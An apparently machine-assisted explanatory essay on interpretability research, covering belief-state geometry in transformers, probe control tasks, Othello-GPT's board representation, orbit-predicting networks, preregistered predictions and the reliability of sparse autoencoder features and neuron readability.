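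The observer can't know which state the process is in, but can work out how probable each state is. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state. If η is the current belief state and the observer sees the token *x*, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of making each move between states and emitting the token *x*. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

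If all three states start out equally likely and the first token is A, the belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The table shows the next update if the second token is B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief state after A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible move | 0.7725 | 0.11375 | 0.11375 |
| Probability of producing B | 0.075 | 0.85 | 0.075 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
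| Belief state after B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The first entry in the second row is (0.9 × 0.85) + (0.05 × 0.075) + (0.05 × 0.075) = 0.7725. Each entry in the last row is one of the products divided by their total, about 0.163. State 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier A still counts in favour of state 1. If B had come before A, the first two probabilities would have been swapped.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Plotting the belief state for every possible sequence of tokens produces a fractal, a figure with similar detail at different scales. Anyone who has the three matrices can draw it without training a network. Mess3 came from a 2017 paper by Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield, so the researchers did not invent it to suit this experiment.

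The prediction came from computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must remember to predict a process as well as possible. According to the theory, the observer must distinguish any two pasts that imply different futures. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a network trained to predict Mess3 to have the fractal somewhere in its activations. They looked for it with a linear map, although the theory does not guarantee that a linear map will work. Another researcher had hand-built a transformer that perfectly predicts a different process from the same study without linearly representing that process's belief states.

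### What was in the activations?

The trained network was a transformer, the usual design for language models, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. For every possible input of up to ten tokens, Shai and colleagues recorded the activations *a* and calculated the correct belief state *b*. They then used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and the list of constants *c* that came closest to satisfying

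b ≈ Wa + c

This requires fitting 195 numbers, but the same 195 have to work for almost 90,000 sequences. When the researchers plotted the results for the final layer, the points formed the predicted fractal.

A flexible enough map might turn almost any set of activations into a chosen picture, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the map to 20% of the inputs, and it worked about as well on the other 80%. They also randomly shuffled which belief state went with which input. The target was still the same fractal, but the fitted map now sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The fractal was less clear in networks saved earlier in training, so it did not come from the network's design alone.

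The Mess3 fractal might have a simpler explanation, which is that the network represents only the next-token probabilities it is trained to predict. In Mess3, each belief state implies a different set of next-token probabilities, and the two are linearly equivalent, so the same fractal would appear whether the network represented belief states or only next-token probabilities.

Shai and colleagues separated them with a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that a new group of three is about to start gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1. So does an observer who knows that the first bit of the group was 1, but the two have different expectations about the bits that follow. If the network represented only next-token probabilities, it would have no reason to distinguish these cases. In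 fact, the distances between its representations closely followed the distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for next-token probabilities. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

This is better evidence for the theory than the fractal, but no single layer contained the predicted figure. The researchers found it only by combining the activations of all the layers. The theory explains why the distinctions would disappear by the final layer, where the network needs only to predict the next token, but it does not specify where they should be before that. The researchers therefore had some freedom in choosing where to look. They also did not intervene on the activations, so they could not show that the network used the belief states it represented.

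### Later tests of the theory

The theory describes what an ideal observer knows, but not how a network calculates it. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues examined single-layer transformers trained on Mess3. They found the expected figure at the end of the network but a different fractal after the attention block. Bayes' rule updates a belief state one token at a time, whereas attention adds up the contributions of all the earlier tokens at once.

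The researchers wrote a new equation for this restricted calculation, which starts with equal probabilities and adds a separate correction for each token. For the sequence AB in the table, it gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which cannot be a belief state because one number is negative. The feed-forward block then has to turn such results into approximately correct probabilities. The equation matched the unexpected fractal, but this is less impressive than a prediction because the researchers had already seen the fractal. The equation also specified how quickly attention should fall off with distance. In one of the networks, each token should have received 55% as much attention as the token after it, and the measured pattern was close to this.

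*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested two hypotheses about how many dimensions a network's representation would need. The data came from five small hidden processes run side by side, with a separate token for each combination of their outputs. The network received 432 different tokens, with nothing to indicate that each had five parts. If it tracked every joint combination of hidden states, its representation would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If it tracked each process separately, it would need 5 × 2 = 10.

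The researchers measured how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The predicted number was 135 if the network represented the processes jointly and 10 if it represented them separately. During training, the number fell to about 10. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint representation, but a network with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain the outcome. Even when the researchers made the processes depend on each other, so that tracking them separately reduced accuracy, the networks still tracked them separately early in training and added dimensions later.

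All these networks learned only from artificial processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models already trained on ordinary text. Without training the models further, they gave each one a sequence of 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model. They used 40 such processes, 30 from families designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, while probes for shuffled or random belief states failed.

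Balcells and colleagues also used the theory to calculate how much more the activations should reveal about the belief states than next-token probabilities could. For Mess3, the theory predicted no difference, and they found none. For the other processes, the size of the difference generally followed the prediction. When they changed the activations to represent another belief state, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new state. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

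The high R² values are less informative than they look. For most types of process, probes also did surprisingly well in controls where the letters were independent or depended only on the previous letter, so the support for the theory comes from the difference between the main results and these controls. The team also selected processes that the models could predict well. Because each belief state includes information about the next token, it remains unclear whether the rest of the information in the belief state affects the models' later predictions.

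*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) also shows how much of a good result can come from something simpler than knowledge of the underlying process. The researchers generated text with a hidden variable that moved between eight states in a ring. A network trained on the text represented the belief states linearly. So did a control network that had seen the same eight states but had not learned their order. Its R² was only about 0.08 lower, and that difference is the part of the result that reflects knowledge of the process.

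Nobody knows the hidden process that generates ordinary text, so researchers cannot calculate the expected shape beforehand. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and similar shapes in the language model Gemma-2-9B. The search found 13 candidates, but it was a much weaker test than looking for one particular fractal because any suitable shape would count. The paper calls the evidence preliminary and notes that groups of features can form such a shape without representing a belief state.

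### A board inferred from legal moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the position of the discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, and the training data did not include the board, the rules or the colours of the discs.

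On new games, the trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another network without the games that began with the move C5, a quarter of all possible games. The new network's error rate was still only 0.02%. An earlier study had also suggested that networks trained on chess moves tracked the board, but it relied on their outputs, whereas Li and colleagues looked for the board in the activations.

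The researchers trained probes to label every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which look for a direction in the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer. On a network with random weights, the error rate was about 27%, so training seemed to have made little difference. They then tried nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks. These were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, but on more than 25% for the random network.

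### Did the probe learn the answer itself?

A nonlinear probe can itself perform some of the computation that researchers attribute to the network. If the activations contain only a list of the moves so far, a powerful enough probe might learn the rules of Othello and reconstruct the board. The probe's success would then reveal little about what the network had computed.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this problem. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. In the matching control task, they gave every word a random label and used it each time the word appeared. For example, *cat* might always be labelled a preposition. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define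 a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe has the highest accuracy on parts of speech, but it learns meaningless labels almost as well. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 and 31.4). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes each word easier to identify.

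Control tasks rely on the assumption that a network's activations don't help a probe predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, because activations that identify a word also make it easier to look up the word's random label. One type of probe in that study scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective. A low selectivity score is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task without help from the network.

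Researchers still adapt the method to new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it succeed at a task when transplanted. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have done well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed their controls.

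Li and colleagues instead used a random network as their control. A random network also preserves some information about the moves, so if the nonlinear probe had been reconstructing the board by itself, it should have scored above 75% on that network. Othello-GPT had therefore probably computed much of the board state, although a random network may also store the moves in a form that is harder for the probe to use.

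Their interventions are better evidence. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that could never occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for these boards, so it must have been using something like the representation that the probe had found.

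### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". Within a year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this was wrong. They used the same network but trained linear probes to label each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

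| Labels | Type of probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The original labels failed because the players alternate. Suppose a direction gives a score of +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc scores +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's, so no cutoff on this direction separates black from white. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining the score with whose turn it is. The linear probes probably reached 75% because they could still recognise empty squares, since whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is.

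The new labels also made interventions simpler. Li and colleagues had needed several rounds of optimisation to change a disc, but Nanda and colleagues could add a single direction to the activations at each layer. This produced an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with an average of 0.02 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same probe accuracies and shows that the linear probe worked even on a one-layer network.

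Li and colleagues were right that the network represented the board, but wrong about how. Similarly, Saussure was right to infer A but probably thought at first that it was a vowel. Both errors were corrected without new evidence of the kind that Hittite provided. Cuny argued that A was a consonant using languages Saussure already knew, and Nanda and colleagues reanalysed a network that was already public. Both corrections also made the system simpler. Li and colleagues' labels, black and white, were still accurate, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into one or the other. Their mistake was to assume that because linear probes failed with these labels, they would fail with any others.

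Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The rules are the same for both players, so a network can use one set of calculations if it tracks which discs belong to the player about to move, even though black and white seem the obvious categories to a person looking at the board. This is easy to see afterwards, but nobody had to publish it as a prediction, and a researcher who tries enough sets of labels will eventually find one that works better. Here the improvement was too large, and the interventions too effective, for chance to be a plausible explanation.

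In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven other language models trained on Othello learned similar features of the board, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one network. But the board does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares. It still responded to changes in the board at this stage, so it probably uses more than one method.

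An accuracy of 99.5% per square also leaves room for mistakes. If errors were independent, about one board in four would have at least one wrong square. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such mistakes follow a pattern. The researchers trained several types of network on Othello and then retrained them to output the board. The boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. On other new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. So the networks seemed to have learned as much about the board as their original task required, and did not rely on the full board when the task changed.

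### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerned planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems it had not seen. A physicist might expect such a network to have learned something equivalent to Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to

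m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

To test this, the researchers retrained the network on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. A few examples should have been enough if the network was already using Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same method recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to a model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

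*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the network's failure partly to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and without accurate positions it could hardly have calculated distances.

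Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates from a simpler simulation, in which one planet orbits a fixed sun. They varied how many past positions the networks could see. Then they used linear probes to look for the forces in Newton's theory and for the size and shape of the planet's orbit, an ellipse of the kind Johannes Kepler described before Newton.

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
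|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve. Two positions give it little to fit, but they are enough to calculate the next step from Newton's law. The network that saw 100 positions predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise, but it represented force less well. Comparing the networks' predictions would therefore have been a poor way to choose the one with the better representation of force.

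Good predictions are therefore weak evidence for a particular mechanism when another mechanism would predict equally well, because the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then close to 1. Training rewards a network for predicting the next position correctly, however it calculates that position. The researchers were right that the positions came from Newton's law, but they would have been wrong to assume that the network had learned that law.

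Even the result for two positions may not show that the network calculates force as a separate step. Over short intervals, the force on a planet is close to a simple combination of three successive positions, so a probe might recover it from a network that merely stores two positions and its prediction of the third. Liu and colleagues did not report an intervention that would settle this. They also point out that a probe can only find a quantity that researchers already know to look for.

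A better test uses cases where the possible mechanisms would produce different results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system whose choice of grammatical gender might depend on a person's profession or on direct information about gender. Both explanations can fit the usual data, however often a researcher repeats the analysis. Only unfamiliar examples, where the two predict different translations, can show which explanation to act on.

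### Predictions recorded first

The Mess3 process fully determines the fractal, so it hardly matters whether the researchers first drew it before or after they examined the network. Most hypotheses about networks leave researchers more choices. They can pick the layer, the labels and the measure of success after seeing some of the results, and a reader cannot tell how many other combinations they tried. Some researchers have started to preregister their predictions, recording them and the standard for success before collecting the data.

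*Not One Belief* (2026) studied a direction in a language model's activations that was supposed to indicate whether an answer was correct. The researchers recorded two predictions about what would happen when a user argued for a wrong answer. They expected the direction to predict the correctness of the model's next answer better than the model's stated confidence did, but its advantage was only 0.06, and the margin of error included zero. They also expected the stated confidence to rise, but it fell by 0.17. The paper reports both predictions as failures and labels almost all its other findings as exploratory. Without the recorded predictions, the researchers could easily have presented one of those findings as what they had been looking for.

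Researchers can still revise their hypotheses after preregistering them. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people merge trained networks, revised its hypotheses after the first result. It kept the original verdict and recorded the new hypotheses before running the next experiments, so readers can see which predictions came before which data.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which examines the rules that language models keep or lose during training, also recorded in advance what results would count against its predictions. Of the seven that applied, two occurred. The researchers then trained networks from three new random starting points, using the same settings, and have not evaluated or plotted them. They are reserving these networks to test predictions they have already written down. The evidence for that test already exists but has not been examined,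 as with the tablets at Boğazköy before anyone could read them.

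## How well are the features found by sparse autoencoders confirmed?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activations as sums of a few entries from its learned dictionary. Researchers treat each entry as a candidate feature and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". In a March 2025 paper, Anthropic described features as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations". People can understand many of the entries, but it is much less certain that the network uses them in its computations. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have had to look for indirect tests.

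### Why did researchers posit superposition?

Many neurons do not seem to represent a single thing, although researchers originally hoped that each one would. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

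Superposition became the leading explanation for why each neuron takes part in several features, because this will happen if the features' directions overlap. Like Saussure's A, superposition was a hidden cause that would account for an irregularity in the evidence.

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. A network with five features and two dimensions kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present. When they were usually absent, it kept all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

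For example, suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions. "French" has the direction (1, 0), "chemistry" (−0.5, 0.87) and "sport" (−0.5, −0.87), so they are equally spaced around a circle. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of its direction with the activations and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Features present | Activations | French | Chemistry | Sport |
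|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemistry | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French and chemistry | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is present alone and at half strength when one other is present, but when all three are present they cancel out. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more will coincide in only about 0.03% of inputs, so the network can represent a third feature with very little interference. If each is present half the time, two or more will coincide in half of all inputs. Both neurons are polysemantic. The second, for example, rises for chemistry and falls for sport.

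These toy networks are known-answer models. They establish that superposition can happen, but not that it produced the neuron for cats and cars.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Someone who plotted the activations of the three-feature network would see nearly all the points on three rays, and could work out the directions without knowing what they meant. An SAE attempts the same thing in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Anthropic's paper and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) were among the first to apply the method to language models. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as two steps:

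f = σ(Wᵉⁿᶜx + bᵉⁿᶜ)

x̂ = Wᵈᵉᶜf + bᵈᵉᶜ

The encoder turns the activations *x* into *f*, a list with one strength for each dictionary entry. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero and allows none to be negative. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction, a column of Wᵈᵉᶜ, by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of *x*. The two *b* terms are constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

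‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The squared difference between *x* and x̂ penalises inaccuracy. *S*, often the sum of the strengths, penalises using too much of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between the two penalties. A common variant, the TopK SAE, instead keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input.

A rotated dictionary could reconstruct the activations just as accurately, so the preference for few entries determines which coordinate system an SAE finds. In the three-feature network, a single entry can account for most points only if the dictionary's directions lie along the three rays. The result is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the network's features are sparse.

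SAEs also assume that activations are sums of fixed directions, and the researcher chooses how many entries the dictionary has. An SAE still produces a dictionary when these assumptions are wrong. For example, Leask and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2 represents the days of the week as a ring, which an SAE has to cover with several separate entries.

Even if the assumptions are right, the penalty can favour the wrong units. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six entries could describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary of nine could have a separate entry for each combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and *S* adds up the strengths, the penalty for using both is 2λ. A single "blue square" entry pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only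 √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the combined entry gives a lower training loss, although the network has no such feature.

### Labels and interventions

Researchers usually label an entry by looking at text that activates it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) had a language model write the labels, then tested how well each label distinguished 100 passages that activated the entry from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, where guessing would score about 0.5, and a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8. The typical label is therefore informative but far from exact.

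Interventions are a more demanding test. In 2024, Anthropic set a "Golden Gate Bridge" entry in one of its Claude models to a very high level, an experiment mentioned in The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*. The model then brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* reports that changing SAE entries in Llama-3-8B also changed the model's output, with only a small loss of performance. The labels were based on the models' input, but the effects appeared in their output, so the results could easily have contradicted the labels.

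If adding an entry changes the output as its label predicts, that is good evidence that the entry points in a useful direction, but an entry can pass this test despite large errors. Suppose an entry has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with a feature that the network uses, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Adding 10 units of the entry adds 7 units of the real feature, so the output may still change as the label predicts.

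Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a more basic problem with interpreting interventions. Hewitt trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added, and found two directions that each steered towards one task but together steered towards a third, unrelated task. Neither result should have been possible if directions always acted as separate features that add up. A successful intervention at one strength therefore may not reveal what a direction does at another. Hewitt searched for these directions deliberately, so the results do not show that ordinary SAE entries behave this way.

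SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produce many entries that look interpretable, so a readable label doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. The usual average scores often fail to distinguish these entries from those in trained networks. A likely reason is that text itself is sparse. Most passages contain no Korean, for example, and a random network will still give Korean characters different activations from English ones. Some entries from trained networks clearly depend on learned computation, but researchers need a random network as a control to identify them, much as Hewitt and Liang used random labels to check their probes.

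### The same data, a different dictionary

If an SAE discovers the network's own features, training it again should produce roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose tested this on the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random initial weights.

Since the entries have no natural order, they used an algorithm to pair the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, maximizing the average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the entries passed. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

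Few linguists would trust a method if two people applied it to the same words and agreed on 42% of the lost sounds. But two SAEs that find different features may both be correct, though incomplete. A network may have far more features than an SAE has entries, and each run would then find a different selection.

Paulo and Belrose's larger experiment makes the simplest version of this explanation implausible. They trained seven more SAEs, making nine. If every feature were equally easy to find and each run had a 42% chance of finding it, only about 1% of one dictionary's entries would be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). About 35% were missing. Either some features are much harder to find than others, or many entries are accidents of training. Entries that rarely activated were the least likely to be shared, which fits the idea that rare features are harder to find.

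Some of the unshared entries are easy to interpret, so the labels do not resolve the question. One such entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest available match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, however, entries that appeared in more of the dictionaries had better labels.

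The low agreement results partly from how researchers build SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and a penalty on the sum of the strengths instead of TopK, had found that more than 90% of entries were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with this penalty agree more often. Longer training also increased agreement, whereas larger dictionaries reduced it. Researchers can therefore make the method more repeatable, but repeatability alone doesn't confirm the features, because SAEs with the same assumptions may repeat the same mistake. A dictionary can also work well without being repeatable, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes.

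### Splitting and combining entries

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary raises the same problem as increasing the number of laryngeals, because each addition needs its own evidence. Leask and colleagues tested this by training eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An entry that made the reconstruction more accurate carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse mostly repeated what was already there.

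Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest entries in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error was higher than the larger one's by 0.77 on text with the phrase and by 0.48 on text without it. The new entry therefore had traces of its own, unlike the proposed laryngeal h₄.

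Many other entries were finer or combined versions of existing ones. Anthropic had earlier found that an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues also found entries in larger dictionaries that each resembled several entries in smaller ones, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

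*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes a "meta-SAE", trained on the 49,152 directions in another SAE's dictionary to test whether combined entries could be split. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each direction. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words beginning with a capital *E*. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right original entry out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

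The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein entry may contain something that its parts do not. Like the original SAE, the meta-SAE is designed to find sparse combinations, so its parts are no more certain to be the network's units than "Einstein" was. Still, the result undermines the hope that a large enough dictionary will stop at indivisible features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for a particular task. This is sensible for a tool, but it means that the number of entries doesn't show how many features the network has. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

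### The part that no entry explains

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. The difference between *x* and x̂, which some researchers call dark matter, corresponds to the word forms that a reconstructed language leaves unexplained. Saussure could list his exceptions, such as the unexpected long *ā* in the word for "sweet", and a reader could consider each one, but an SAE's errors are lists of numbers that don't indicate what is missing.

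Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but by smaller and smaller amounts. In Leask and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 Small, the error fell from 2.72 with 768 entries to 1.14 with 98,304, and the last doubling removed only 0.07. The largest dictionary contains about 151 million adjustable numbers, more than GPT-2 Small. A linguist who could add sounds this freely to a reconstructed language would also leave fewer exceptions, so the falling error is weak evidence that the added entries are real.

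How much the remaining reconstruction error matters depends on how it is measured. When Leask and colleagues replaced the activations of a GPT-2 layer with the largest dictionary's reconstruction, they preserved 98% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. That percentage is relative to setting the layer's activations to zero, which damages the model so badly that 2% of the damage can still be a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available usually reduced a model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Leo Gao, another SAE researcher, largely agreed that the usual percentages are misleading. Neel Nanda replied that the damage is difficult to convert into computation, and that SAEs may be useful despite the damage.

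The remainder could consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would capture, or of structures such as rings that do not fit the method's assumptions. The entry for "make sure" shows that some of it comes from features the dictionary lacks. The small gains from the largest dictionaries suggest that missing features may not explain all of it. Anthropic's team once aimed to decompose networks completely. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months.

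### Were the neurons readable after all?

The case for SAEs began with evidence that individual neurons seemed not to represent single features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread that evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* identifies the original example of superposition as a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. But no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that could serve as an example.

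Cammarata blames most of the unreadable neurons in Inception v1 on its architecture and on poor tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in smaller networks should respond to more unrelated things, but they only became less specific. For example, a smaller network might have one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is stronger evidence against superposition than the readable neurons alone, because the two explanations predict different results for smaller networks.

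The evidence for language models is less direct. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately, and about 7% have two related roles. Another 2–4% remain unexplained. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models differ and the tools have improved since then.

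Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role grows outwards like a branch. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The explanation is plausible for this neuron, but a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two things, as the teenage Saussure did with his fifteen roots. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and how weak an activation one considers.

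Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, relied less on judgements of this kind. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested what the descriptions could predict:

- A language model used them to tell whether a passage would activate a neuron, with 95% accuracy. The alternative was random text, which makes this fairly easy.
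- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching off a neuron.
- Text written to fit the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is especially convincing because someone who had misunderstood a neuron would be unlikely to write such text. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

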